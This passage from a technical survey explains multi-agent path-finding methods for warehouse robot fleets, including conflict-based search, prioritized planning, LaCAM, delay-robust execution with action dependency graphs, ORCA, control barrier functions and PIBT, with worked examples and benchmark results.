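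- In one copy, R1 may not be at x at step 1. R1 waits for a step, and the flowtime rises from 4 to 5.
- In the other copy, R2 may not be at x at step 1. R2 waits instead, and the flowtime is again 5.

Neither copy contains another conflict, so either one gives a finished plan. The split loses no valid plan, because no valid plan has both robots at x at step 1. If conflicts remain, the planner keeps splitting, always choosing the copy with the lowest flowtime. Adding a ban can't lower the flowtime, so the first conflict-free plan the planner chooses is optimal.

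The number of copies can grow very quickly. Suppose 40 robots meet in pairs at 20 separate junctions like this one. Each split settles one junction and adds one step, so every copy with fewer than 20 bans has a lower flowtime than a finished plan. The basic method works through all of these copies first, about a million in total, even though the junctions are independent and any choice at each would have worked. Refinements avoid some of this work, but Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* that the method's running time is still exponential in the worst case. If no plan exists, the basic search never ends, so a program should run one of the fast existence tests first.

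Bounded-suboptimal versions are faster because they accept a plan whose flowtime is within a user-set factor of the best, such as 1.25. The lowest flowtime among the unfinished copies is a lower bound on the best plan's flowtime. The planner may continue with any copy whose flowtime is at most 1.25 times this bound, and it prefers copies with few conflicts left. In the example, the original paths have a flowtime of 80 and a finished plan has 100, which is exactly 1.25 times 80. The planner can go straight to a finished plan with 20 splits instead of a million. The factor holds on every instance, but a crowded floor may still require a huge number of splits.

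### One agent at a time

Priority-order planning needs only one path search per agent. The first agent takes its shortest path, and each later agent takes the shortest path that avoids the paths already planned. This is fast, but Zheng and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to find a plan, and a plan it does find may not be optimal.

A floor with four cells is enough to make it fail. The centre, C, has a dead end on three sides: W to the west, E to the east and N to the north. R1 has to go from W to E, and R2 from E to W. If R1 plans first, it drives through C and reaches E at step 2. R2 then has no way out of E, because R1 is in C at step 1 and the two would have to swap places at step 2. If R2 plans first, R1 is stuck in the same way. But there is a plan:

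| Step | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | W | E |
| 1 | C | E |
| 2 | N | C |
| 3 | C | W |
| 4 | E | W |

One robot has to step aside into N, but whichever robot plans first takes the direct route.

*Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that searches through possible priority orders instead of fixing one in advance. When the paths of R1 and R2 collide, the method considers two cases, one in which R1 has priority and one in which R2 does. These priority rules are much stricter than the bans in conflict-based search, which apply only at one vertex and one time step. Under a priority rule, the lower-priority agent must avoid the other's path for its entire journey (*An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms*, 2025). Trying several orders often helps, but on the four-cell floor both orders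 fail, while conflict-based search finds the plan.

### Floors where planning in order always works

*Complete Decentralized Method for On-Line Multi-Robot Trajectory Planning in Valid Infrastructures* (Čáp, Vokřínek and Kleiner, 2015) describes floor layouts, now usually called well-formed, where this failure can't happen. Robots may park only in certain places, here called bays, and any two bays must be connected by a path that avoids all the others, so parked robots never block other robots.

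Suppose a parked robot must drive to a bay that no other robot is using or heading for. In the worst case, it can stay where it is until every robot already moving has parked, and then drive there. Staying is safe because the other robots planned their paths around its current bay, and the drive is safe because its route avoids all the other bays. A collision-free path therefore always exists, and the planner looks for the fastest one. Čáp and colleagues show that, for a fixed division of space and time, the computing time grows only with the square of the number of robots. They designed the method for robots that plan their own paths, but a central planner can use it too.

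The four-cell floor is well-formed if W, E and N are the bays and C is the aisle. The robots aren't allowed to swap directly because each one's destination is occupied, but an operator can send R1 to N, then R2 to W, then R1 to E. Planning these trips in order produces the plan in the table.

*Prioritized Planning Algorithms for Trajectory Coordination of Multiple Mobile Robots* (2014) gives a more general condition for a single round of trips. Each robot must have a path that avoids the start positions of all robots that plan after it and the goal positions of all robots that plan before it. A planner can check this condition for a given planning order before any robot moves.

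Well-formed layouts guarantee progress, but not efficiency. In the worst case, the robots travel one after another, although many can usually drive at the same time. The layout also takes up space, because the aisles must stay free of parked robots. Sanjay and Li warn that in layouts that are not well-formed, a path already planned through a bottleneck can permanently deadlock the fleet if the planner is not allowed to change it.

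### Searching joint positions lazily

LaCAM doesn't need a special layout. It searches the fleet's joint positions. These positions, and the combined moves from each one, are far too numerous to list, so the planner in *LaCAM* (2022) generates one combined move at a time using a fast rule. This is usually PIBT, which plans a single step and is explained in a later section.

If the rule leads back to a joint position that LaCAM has already visited, LaCAM adds a constraint on where one agent must go next and tries again. On the four-cell floor, suppose the rule lets R1 choose first. R1 would move to C, but R2 couldn't get out of its way, so the rule leaves both robots where they are. LaCAM then tries constraints on R1's next move. If R1 must go to N, R2 can enter C, and both robots can go on to their goals.

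If necessary, LaCAM adds constraints until it has tried every combined move. It is therefore complete, as *Engineering LaCAM* (2023) states, meaning that it finds a plan in finite time if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. The search can still take very long, because a large fleet has so many joint positions. In practice, the rule often leads to the goals after the search has visited very few of these positions, but only Push and Rotate has a polynomial bound.

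The first plan may contain a lot of unnecessary waiting. A later version, LaCAM*, keeps searching for better plans and eventually finds an optimal one, so *Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2023) calls it eventually optimal. If an operator stops the search early, LaCAM* doesn't guarantee how good the plan is.

Large neighborhood search also improves a plan that is already collision-free. It replans the paths of a few agents around everyone else's and keeps the result only if it is better. It can stop at any time because the current plan is always collision-free, but it can get stuck with a plan that isn't optimal. Some versions start from paths that still collide and repair them step by step, so they have no safe plan to execute until the repair is complete.

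### Looking a few steps ahead

When robots keep receiving new goals, a plan for the whole journey soon goes out of date. Rolling-horizon planning therefore checks for collisions only within a window, such as the next ten steps. The robots carry out the first five steps, and then the planner computes the next ten. The robots don't collide because they never reach the unchecked part of their paths.

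Planning over a limited window does not guarantee progress, as the face-to-face standoff in the first section showed. A longer window can help but takes longer to plan. Rolling Horizon Collision Resolution (RHCR), the best-known planner of this kind, replans the whole fleet at once and slows down sharply in dense traffic.

*Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF*, from May 2026, uses a short window for much larger fleets. At every time step, the planner does the following:

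1. It gives each agent a short guidance path, starting from the previous plan where possible. A guidance path may collide with others, but each collision counts against it.
2. It adjusts these paths one agent at a time, to spread the traffic out.
3. It runs LaCAM for a few steps ahead. Agents follow their guidance where they can do so without colliding.
4. The fleet carries out only the first step, and the process starts again.

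On a simulated warehouse floor, this took less than a second per step for 10,000 agents, and throughput was about 30% higher than with PIBT alone. RHCR could not keep up with 2,000 agents on the same floor. The guidance in this test covered eight steps and the plan covered five. On a map with one-cell-wide corridors, a planner with coarser guidance for the whole map did better, probably because agents entered a corridor while oncoming traffic was still outside the window.

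More computation did not always help. When the researchers used spare time to improve each short plan with LaCAM*, throughput fell. Windows of 20 steps also helped little, since agents receive new goals that the planner can't predict. Even an optimal plan for the next few steps is not necessarily best for the fleet over a whole day.

The table compares what these methods guarantee if each has enough time to finish. PUSH is Sanjay and Li's planner from the first section.

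| Method | No collisions | Every agent arrives | Efficiency | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-based search | yes | if a plan exists | optimal | tens of agents |
| Bounded-suboptimal versions | yes | if a plan exists | within a factor the user sets | more than the optimal version |
| Priority-order planning | yes | on well-formed layouts | there, no worse than taking turns | time grows with the square of the number of agents |
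| LaCAM | yes | if a plan exists | no bound (LaCAM*: optimal in the end) | 1,000 agents |
| Large neighborhood search | yes, from a collision-free start | if they do in the first plan | no worse than the first plan | 10,000 agents, as part of PUSH |
| RHCR | yes | no guarantee | no bound | 1,000 agents |
| Lifelong LaCAM with local guidance | yes | no guarantee | no bound | 10,000 agents |
| PUSH | yes | on biconnected graphs, if tasks take no time | no bound | 10,000 agents |

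### The League of Robot Runners

Researchers often test their planners on different maps and under different rules, which makes the results hard to compare. The League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics, gives everyone the same simulated floors. Chan, Chen and colleagues set out the rules in *The League of Robot Runners*. In each time step, a robot can move forward one cell, turn 90 degrees or wait. The planner normally has one second per step, and a simulator checks every plan for collisions. A robot receives a new task whenever it completes one, and the planner that completes the most tasks wins.

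The planner that won in 2023, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, combined PIBT with large neighborhood search. The next season ended in March 2025. It drew 1,513 submissions from 50 teams, according to Chen (2026), in *[2nd CFP] League of Robot Runners, 2026 Edition!*. A team called No Man's Sky won the track for assigning tasks to robots, as *GRAND* (2025) reports, and was one of the top two in the combined track, where teams assign the tasks and plan the paths.

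A planner written by an AI coding agent has since beaten both of these top entries. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex Astra the code of earlier planners and had it write, test and revise a new one, which took 42 hours and cost about $700 in usage. The new planner completed more tasks than either entry on all five instances they tried, which all use the same floor with 819 free cells.

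| Robots | Time steps | Tasks, better of the two 2024 entries | Tasks, AI-written planner | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 687 | 737 | 7% |
| 200 | 600 | 1,219 | 1,357 | 11% |
| 400 | 800 | 2,384 | 2,648 | 11% |
| 700 | 1,000 | 2,611 | 2,790 | 7% |
| 800 | 2,000 | 3,151 | 4,253 | 35% |

With 800 robots, the floor is 97.7% full and only 19 cells are free. Jiang and colleagues had called this case a research challenge in 2024. Early versions of the new planner ran out of time or deadlocked on it after only 54 tasks. Much of the later improvement came from turning waiting robots towards their next move in advance and from simulating a few steps ahead before choosing a move.

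Even so, the fleet of 800 completed about 2.1 tasks per step, compared with about 3.3 for the fleet of 400. Beyond a certain density, extra robots mostly get in one another's way. The competition also compares planners only with one another, so the results don't show how far the winners are from the best possible plan.

The 2026 edition adds random delays, which the next section covers. It closed on July 22, with results due on August 7. In October, Eder and colleagues wrote that the organisers hadn't yet released the archives of any competition after 2024.

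### When time runs out

If the planner exceeds its time limit in the League, all robots wait for that step while it continues computing. Every extra second delays the whole fleet by one step (Yukhnevich and Andreychuk, 2026, *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations*). Under this rule, the planner failure described in the first section, which happens once every twelve days, stops the fleet for about a second.

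Waiting is always safe in the standard model, but robots can often do better by continuing with an old plan. A fleet that plans ten steps and replans after five still has five checked steps left if the new plan is late. Like PUSH, Yukhnevich and Andreychuk's planner, Enhanced PIBT, keeps the unused steps of each robot's old plan as a backup. These steps stay safe because the planner checks every other robot's new plan against them.

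Repeated failures are more serious, because waiting doesn't make the traffic easier to plan. In the tests of *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF*, RHCR often found no plan in time for 1,000 agents in an empty hall of 48 by 48 cells. It then fell back on a simpler method that left many agents waiting. This caused no collisions, but the waiting agents made the congestion worse until the fleet came to a standstill. The researchers counted a run as failed once more than half the agents had stopped moving.

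A fallback can also guarantee progress. Coding agents wrote a second planner for Eder and colleagues, this time for simulated warehouses of KNAPP, a warehouse automation company. One part of the planner proposes moves that should increase throughput. Another part approves a move only if it is collision-free and leaves a recovery plan that can bring all the robots back to a known set of positions. This set has more positions than robots, so from there any robot can reach any position as others shift into the gaps, as in a sliding puzzle.

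If the oldest unfinished goal has been pending too long, the program stops normal traffic, carries out the recovery plan and takes the robot assigned to that goal there. Eder and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions about the layout and the robots, the fleet never collides and completes every goal that nobody withdraws or replaces.

The first version restricted movement so much that the robots moved almost one at a time and completed hardly any orders. The final version was faster because it approved many moves at once, as long as each left a way back. It completed 775 orders per hour with 65 robots, compared with 488 for KNAPP's tuned planner.

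## Keeping a plan safe when robots run late or fail

A collision-free plan assumes that every robot is exactly on time, but real robots slip, slow down under heavy loads and stop for fallen objects. A planner can allow for this by leaving gaps in the timetable. Alternatively, the robots can ignore the timetable and keep only the order in which they pass through each cell. Keeping the order prevents collisions and deadlocks, provided every delay eventually ends.

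### One step late

At the junction x in the previous section, R1 drives from west to east and R2 from south to north. Suppose the plan makes R2 wait one step, so that R1 is at x at step 1 and R2 is there at step 2. If R1 sets off one step late and R2 keeps to the plan, both are at x at step 2 and collide.

Braking just before a collision can still leave a robot permanently blocked. *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding* (Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot whose only route runs through another robot's goal, so the plan sends it through first. If it is one step late and the other robot takes that cell first, the other robot stays there and the late one can never reach its own goal.

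A fleet can always stay safe by stopping every robot until the late one has caught up. Kottinger, Geft and colleagues call this repair trivial in *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2023), but it wastes a lot of time in a large fleet. If each of 1,000 robots has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a delay at every step, at least one robot is delayed in about 63% of steps.

### Plans with slack

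A $k$-robust plan stays collision-free if no robot is more than $k$ steps late. To make one, the planner keeps each cell free for $k$ extra steps after a robot is due to be there. *Robust Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery with Delays* (2023) stores these extra reservations along with each path, so that robots planning later avoid them too. At the junction, R2 would then enter x at step $2+k$ instead of step 2. With $k=3$ it enters at step 5, and R1 can be up to three steps late.

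If R1 is four steps late, the two robots collide unless the fleet replans. Four separate one-step delays make it just as late.

The gaps also take up space. Even with $k=1$, robots driving in a column must leave an empty cell between them. *A Real-Time Rescheduling Algorithm for Multi-robot Plan Execution* (Feng, Paul and colleagues, 2024) requires this gap because a robot could otherwise hit one that stops suddenly in front of it. In simulations from *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-Offs for MAPF Under ADG-Based Realistic Execution* (Yan, Li and colleagues), the choice of $k$ made little difference with few robots, but robust plans did much worse in crowded settings.

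### Keeping the order instead of the timetable

Hönig, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Kinematic Constraints*, showed how to extract the passing order from a finished plan. A later version, the action dependency graph, comes from Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues (2019), in *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses*. It works as follows:

1. Each move, turn or other action in the plan becomes a vertex of the graph. An arrow leads from each of a robot's actions to its next one.
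2. If two robots use the same cell, an arrow leads from the action with which the first robot leaves it to the action with which the second enters it.
3. Each robot reports when it has finished an action.
4. A robot may start an action only when all the actions with arrows leading to it are finished.

At the junction, a single arrow runs from R1's move out of x to R2's move into x. If R1 is an hour late, R2 waits an hour.

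The graph adds some execution time even when every robot is on schedule. In the original plan, R2 enters x while R1 is leaving. With the graph, R2 can't set off until R1 is completely out, so it reaches x at step 3 instead of step 2. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) notes that, for this reason, plans in which robots follow one another closely take longer to execute.

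Building the graph takes polynomial time, because a program only has to compare pairs of actions. Hönig and colleagues tested it in an Amazon Robotics simulator with 50 robots, 600 shelves and eight stations where people pick goods. No robots collided, and the stations were in use 24% of the time. When every robot instead had to wait for the slowest at each step, station use fell to 9%. In another test, six physical robots shared a floor with six simulated ones. None collided, even when the researchers changed one robot's top speed and added an unexpected obstacle.

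Many warehouses already use a simpler method, in which robots plan separately and reserve cells in a shared table. *Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?* argues that the dependency graph is just as robust to delays as this method.

### Why the order is enough

Suppose two robots both use cell c. The graph has an arrow from the first robot's move out of c to the second robot's move into c, so the second can't start moving in until the first is completely out, and they are never in c at the same time. Two robots also can't swap places head-on, because each would have to leave its cell before the other could start moving. This argument relies only on the order of moves, so it holds for any delay.

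If some actions are unfinished but no robot can move, every unfinished action must be waiting for another unfinished action. The plan has only finitely many actions, so this chain of waiting must eventually return to an action it has already passed, which makes a cycle. Therefore, if the graph has no cycles, at least one robot can always move while any actions are unfinished. If every action that starts also finishes, all the robots arrive.

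A valid plan almost always gives a graph without cycles. Every arrow leads to an action in the same step or a later one, so a cycle can only consist of actions in a single step. This happens when robots that fill a ring rotate, each moving into the next one's place, which real robots could only do in exact unison. A program can find such cycles before the robots set off, and a planner can avoid them. However, the methods of Demaine and colleagues and of Guo and Yu for completely full floors rely on these rotations, so robots can't use the graph to execute their plans.

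The robots can keep the order without a central program. In *Multi-Agent Path Finding with Delay Probabilities*, Ma, Kumar and Koenig (2016) prove the same two guarantees for robots that message one another directly, and they show how to leave out redundant messages. Fioravantes and colleagues put a counter on each cell instead. A robot enters a cell only when its counter shows that all the robots before it have passed. They prove that, with these counters, $k$ one-step delays anywhere in the fleet raise the makespan by at most $k$.

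### A robot that never moves again

If a robot breaks down permanently, the argument that robots won't collide still holds, but the argument that they won't deadlock fails because one action never finishes. Robots due to pass through the broken robot's cell wait forever, and so do the robots waiting for them. A single breakdown in a busy aisle can therefore stop much of the fleet.

The planner then has to find new routes. In Hönig and colleagues' 2019 system, a robot that detects an unexpected obstacle stops, discards its remaining commands and notifies the planner. During replanning, the other robots carry out part of the old plan, made up of each robot's next few actions (ten in the simulation) and every action these depend on. The new plan starts from where the robots will be when that part is finished. Replanning took 15 seconds on average for the 50 robots, but none of them ran out of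 actions to carry out.

Whether other robots can get around a failed one depends on the layout. On a biconnected floor, blocking any one cell leaves all the others connected, but a robot that stops halfway between two cells blocks both. If a robot fails in a corridor one cell wide, someone may have to remove it.

### Changing the order

Keeping the planned order is safe but can waste time. *Speedup Techniques for Switchable Temporal Plan Graph Optimization* (Jiang, Lin and Li, 2024) gives an example in which two robots must pass through the same cell and the one scheduled to go first is two steps late. If the other robot waits, the late one arrives after 4 steps and the other after 7, for a total (flowtime) of 11. If the other robot goes first instead, the late one arrives after 5 steps and the other after 4, for a flowtime of 9.

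Switching the order in which two robots pass through a cell can cause deadlock. Suppose R1 drives through a corridor from cell p to cell q, and R2 drives from q to p. The same robot must go first at both cells. If R1 goes first at p but R2 goes first at q, each ends up waiting for the other to move. *Bidirectional Temporal Plan Graph* (2024) describes a method for finding in advance the places where either order is safe. There, whichever robot arrives first can go first, with no further computation.

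Feng and colleagues search for the best order for the whole fleet by deciding, one cell at a time, which of two robots goes first. As in conflict-based search, they split the problem into two copies, one for each order, and discard any copy whose graph contains a cycle. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on a warehouse map, there were about 15,400 such decisions on average. Their program groups decisions that must go the same way, which reduced these to about 2,400 groups. Together with other improvements, this cut the average search time from 3.8 seconds to 0.12 on instances that every version could solve. Earlier exact methods were often too slow for 100 robots.

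*Receding Horizon Re-ordering of Multi-Agent Execution Schedules* (2023) takes another approach, repeatedly solving a smaller optimization problem as the robots drive.

No method can be fast on every instance unless P = NP. Kottinger and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to get within some constant factor of the fewest extra delays that make a disrupted plan safe again. In one of their examples, a robot should wait two steps, because if it waits only one, it gets in the way of another robot, which then has to let a line of 100 robots pass. Fioravantes and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard to decide whether a fleet can still finish on time after a single one-step delay.

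These results limit how much lost time a fleet can recover, but they don't affect its safety. Feng and colleagues prove that the planned order remains free of deadlock after any finite delay. A program can therefore look for a better order as long as time allows, and keep the old one if it finds none.

### Testing planners with realistic robots

Most tests of planners use the standard model, in which robots start, stop and turn instantly. Yan and colleagues instead ran the plans in a physics-based simulator, using an action dependency graph. Their robots need at least three seconds for a quarter turn and two to cross a cell, so a route with many turns can take much longer than it would in the standard model.

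Planners that took turning into account reduced the average execution time by 27 to 33% compared with planners using the standard model. Including speed and acceleration reduced it by a further 17 to 20%. These planners did better even when the simpler ones had found plans with the lowest possible flowtime, so the planner that performs best in an idealized test may do worse with real robots. But planning with turns reduced the largest number of robots a planner could handle by up to 40%.

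In those tests, each robot had only one goal. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the simulator to fleets that keep receiving new goals. The new version, LSMART, also simulates late messages and planners that run out of time. The study covered six maps, two of them warehouses, with up to 2,000 robots. The researchers ran ten 600-second simulations for each setting and number of robots.

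With few robots, throughput was highest when the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned often, but longer plans did better with many robots. Replanning more often didn't always help, because the planner has to predict where each robot will be when the new plan starts, and those predictions were never exactly right. Again, planners that accounted for turning did better as long as they finished in time. Optimal planners had little advantage over fast suboptimal ones on instances that both could solve. The study didn't run the same planners under idealized conditions, so it doesn't measure how much their ranking changes.

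### The protective stop

The dependency graph covers only robots that report to it. It can't account for a fallen box, a person who steps into an aisle or a robot that has lost track of its position. For these cases, robots have a protective stop. A sensor such as a laser scanner scans the floor ahead, and the robot brakes without waiting for the planner if anything comes too close.

The sensor must see at least as far as the robot needs to stop. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t$ and deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

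$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The robots in LSMART drive at up to 2 m/s and accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Suppose they can brake at the same rate and take 0.2 seconds to react:

| Case | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s, full braking | 0.4 m | 1 m | 1.4 m |
| 1 m/s, full braking | 0.2 m | 0.25 m | 0.45 m |
| 2 m/s, half the braking force | 0.4 m | 2 m | 2.4 m |

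Two robots approaching each other at full speed need twice the distance, or 2.8 m. If a shelf hides a person until the robot is 1 m away, a longer sensing range doesn't help, and the robot must pass the shelf at about 1.6 m/s or less to stop in time.

ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, generally requires trucks that operate where people may be present to detect a person in their path and stop before hitting them. A truck must be able to do this whatever plan the fleet is following. In the dependency graph, such a stop is handled like any other delay, and the robots behind wait until the truck reports that it has moved on.

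### What the checks assume

In operation, a fleet avoids collisions through two checks that take little computation. Before a robot enters a cell, the robot that the plan puts ahead of it there must have reported leaving. While a robot drives, the floor ahead must be clear for at least its stopping distance. Neither check requires the best plan or gets harder when the planning problem does.

Both checks depend on the equipment working properly. A lost message only makes a robot wait longer, but a false report that a cell is empty can cause a collision. Robots must also stay close to their planned paths, or they may stick out into cells that the graph treats as free. The scanner has to detect whatever is in the way, including low objects and overhanging loads. The brakes have to work as well as the calculation assumes, even with a full load on a worn or wet floor. Central control doesn't remove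 these risks, as the collision of three robots in an Ocado warehouse in 2021 showed (see the section on warehouse fleets).

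## What agents can guarantee with local rules

Under a local rule, each robot chooses its moves using what it senses nearby and the messages it receives from nearby robots, so no computer needs to track the whole fleet. Local rules can guarantee that robots won't collide, however large the fleet, as long as every robot follows the rule and always has a safe move available. It is harder to guarantee that the robots will make progress toward their goals, because a robot that knows only its surroundings often can't tell whether it should wait, push ahead or back out.

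### Half a correction each

The best-known local rule for an open floor is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which van den Berg, Guy, Lin and Manocha published in *Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (2011). Several times a second, each robot picks a new velocity, assuming that all the robots will then keep their velocities for a time $\tau$.

Take two round robots, A and B. Let $p$ be B's position relative to A, $v = v_A - v_B$ their relative velocity, and $r$ the sum of their radii. After time $t$, the distance between their centres is $|p - tv|$, so they collide within the time $\tau$ if

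$$|p - tv| < r \quad \text{for some } t \text{ with } 0 < t \le \tau.$$

Dividing by $t$ gives $|p/t - v| < r/t$, so $v$ lies in a disk with centre $p/t$ and radius $r/t$. The disks for all times up to $\tau$ fill a cone with a rounded tip. This cone, called the velocity obstacle, contains every relative velocity that leads to a collision by time $\tau$.

If $v$ is inside the cone, both robots compute the smallest change $u$ that would move it to the edge, and each makes half of the change. Let $n$ be the direction pointing straight out of the cone at that spot on the edge. A may choose any new velocity $v_A'$, and B any new velocity $v_B'$, with

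$$(v_A' - v_A - u/2)\cdot n \ge 0, \qquad (v_B' - v_B + u/2)\cdot n \le 0.$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives $(v_A' - v_B' - v - u)\cdot n \ge 0$, so the new relative velocity lies on the outer side of the line that touches the cone at $v+u$. The cone is convex, so all of it lies on the inner side. The robots therefore can't collide within time $\tau$, even if they exchange no messages.

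Suppose the robots have a radius of 0.5 m, are 4 m apart and drive straight at each other at 1 m/s, with $\tau$ set to 4 seconds. Their relative velocity is 2 m/s, which is 0.5 m/s from the nearest edge of the cone. Each robot changes its velocity by 0.25 m/s, almost entirely sideways, and they just clear each other. The left and right edges are equally near, so both robots need the same tie-breaking rule, such as "turn left".

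Each neighbour rules out half of all velocities. The robot takes the velocity closest to its preferred one that no neighbour rules out, up to its top speed. This is an optimisation problem with two unknowns and one linear constraint per neighbour. ORCA solves it with a linear programming method that adds the constraints one at a time, in expected time proportional to the number of neighbours.

In a dense crowd, the constraints may leave no permitted velocity. ORCA then chooses the velocity that minimizes the largest constraint violation, but it can no longer guarantee that the robots won't collide. A designer can avoid this by computing the constraints as if all the robots were standing still, because standing still is then always permitted. But this restricts the robots' velocities so much that a dense crowd may stop moving. This approach also requires robots that can stop instantly, since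 ORCA doesn't account for braking.

### A limit on closing speed

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, start from the braking distance instead. Let $d$ be the distance between two robots, $c$ the speed at which they are closing in on each other, and $D$ the distance they must keep. If $\alpha$ is the sum of their maximum accelerations, they get closer by $c^2/(2\alpha)$ while braking as hard as they can. They can therefore stay at least $D$ apart if

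$$d - \frac{c^2}{2\alpha} \ge D, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad h = \sqrt{2\alpha(d-D)} - c \ge 0.$$

The quantity $h$ is the closing speed they still have to spare. To keep it from becoming negative, Wang and colleagues limit how fast it may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h^3,$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. When $h$ is large, it may fall quickly, but at zero it may not fall at all. If the robots always use up the whole allowance, $h(t) = h_0/\sqrt{1+2\gamma h_0^2 t}$, which gets smaller and smaller but never reaches zero. A function used in this way is called a control barrier function.

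If the robots are approaching head-on and their combined braking is $a$, the condition becomes

$$a \ge \alpha\,\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\alpha(d-D)}} - \gamma h^3.$$

At the limit, where $h=0$, the fraction equals 1, so they must brake at full strength $\alpha$. Before that, they can brake more gently or not at all.

The condition is linear in the robots' accelerations, so each robot can again solve a small problem with one constraint per neighbour. Each pair of robots divides the full condition between them, and the robot that can accelerate harder takes the larger share. When Wang and colleagues had three small robots and a larger, slower-braking one cross the same area, the small ones turned aside while the large one kept going. A robot that doesn't know its neighbours' maximum acceleration can start with a low estimate and raise it when it sees them accelerate harder, because a low estimate only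 makes it more careful.

The proof assumes that every robot applies the rule, can accelerate in any direction, and can satisfy all its constraints at once. It also requires robots to be able to reverse. Suppose two robots with maximum accelerations of 1.2 and 0.6 m/s² approach each other, each moving at 0.6 m/s. The formula allows 0.4 m for braking, but the robots need 0.15 m and 0.3 m to stop, or 0.45 m in total. The formula's distance is shorter because the more agile robot stops sooner and then backs away, which it can't do if a third robot is right behind it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that in a crowd the constraints may conflict and leave no permitted acceleration.

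### Why fleet size doesn't matter

Robots that are far enough apart can ignore each other. Wang and colleagues prove that a robot only has to consider neighbours within the distance

$$D + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\left(\sqrt[3]{\frac{2\alpha}{\gamma}} + s\right)^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the robot's own maximum acceleration plus the lowest in the fleet, and $s$ is its own top speed plus the highest in the fleet. For the more agile robot in the example, with $D = 0.6$ m and $\gamma = 1$, this distance is about 2.7 m. If all robots stay at least 0.6 m apart, fewer than 90 fit into a circle of that radius, however large the fleet is.

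Each robot therefore solves a problem of limited size, and all the robots can do this at the same time. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, but the robots don't look for the best plan, so this doesn't affect their calculations.

### Safe but stuck

When two robots following the barrier rule meet exactly head-on, each with its goal behind the other, they slow down, stop at the distance $D$ and stay there. The rule restricts only their acceleration along the line between them, so the permitted motion closest to driving straight ahead is to drive straight ahead more slowly, without moving sideways. Two ORCA robots that start from rest in this position also never pass, but creep towards each other ever more slowly.

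A small push doesn't necessarily free deadlocked robots. Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026) write in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* that under earlier, purely local rules of this kind, such deadlocks are stable, so the robots settle back into them. The researchers designed a rule that makes indecision unstable.

Under one local rule, each robot keeps to its given path and changes only its speed. When two paths cross, each robot uses the other's position and velocity to predict when both would enter and leave the stretch where they could come too close. If they would be in that stretch at the same time, the robot that would arrive first tends to speed up and the other tends to slow down. Each robot's controller represents this tendency with a number $z$, which is positive for speeding up.

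In a tie, both robots have $z=0$ and neither gives way. Now suppose A gets slightly ahead, so that its value is $z$ and B's is $-z$. This lead strengthens the evidence that A should go first by some amount $\lambda z$. For small $z$, the rule then simplifies to

$$\tau_z \dot z = (g\lambda - \rho_z)\,z,$$

where $g$ is the controller's sensitivity to evidence, $\rho_z$ is the rate at which a tendency fades, and $\tau_z$ sets the pace. If $g\lambda$ is below $\rho_z$, the small lead disappears. If it is above, the lead grows until one robot is clearly going first. The designer tunes the controller so that $g\lambda$ exceeds $\rho_z$ when a conflict becomes urgent. Distant conflicts then change nothing, while in urgent ones any slight difference between the robots breaks the tie.

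Sinhmar and colleagues prove that robots never collide and every conflict clears in finite time if every robot follows this rule, changing speed is enough to resolve each conflict, and the robot that goes first can keep moving. Each robot's computation grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours it senses. This is the strongest recent result for robots that can't communicate, but its conditions are demanding.

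The theorem also excludes head-on encounters. The stretch to be cleared extends $D/\sin\theta$ from the crossing point, where $\theta$ is the angle between the paths. If the robots must stay $D = 1$ m apart, this distance is 1 m at a right angle and 5.8 m at 10 degrees, and it is unlimited when the paths are parallel. Robots that meet head-on need a path planner to find a new route.

### PIBT: borrowing priority

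Robots moving on a graph can use priorities to decide who goes first. Priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), the fast rule that LaCAM and several competition entries use, plans one step at a time. *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a central program, but it needs only communication between neighbouring agents.

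Priorities alone do not guarantee that every agent has a safe move. Suppose four cells form a ring, labelled a, b, c and d clockwise. Agent R1 is at a and wants to move to b, where R3 is standing. R2 is at d and wants to move to c. R1 has the highest priority and chooses first, followed by R2 and then R3. Once R1 reserves b and R2 reserves c, R3 can neither stay at b nor move to c, and moving to a would mean swapping places with R1.

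PIBT avoids this by lending R1's priority to R3, the robot in its way:

1. R1 reserves b and passes its priority to R3.
2. R3 now chooses before R2. Its goal is a, but it can't swap with R1, so it reserves c and reports back that it can move.
3. R2 finds c taken and waits at d.

If R3 had found no free cell, it would have reported failure and R1 would have had to try another cell. This is the backtracking step. A robot that reaches its goal drops to the lowest priority, while the priority of every other robot rises with each step. The three robots then move as follows:

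| Step | R1 (goal b) | R2 (goal c) | R3 (goal a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | d | b |
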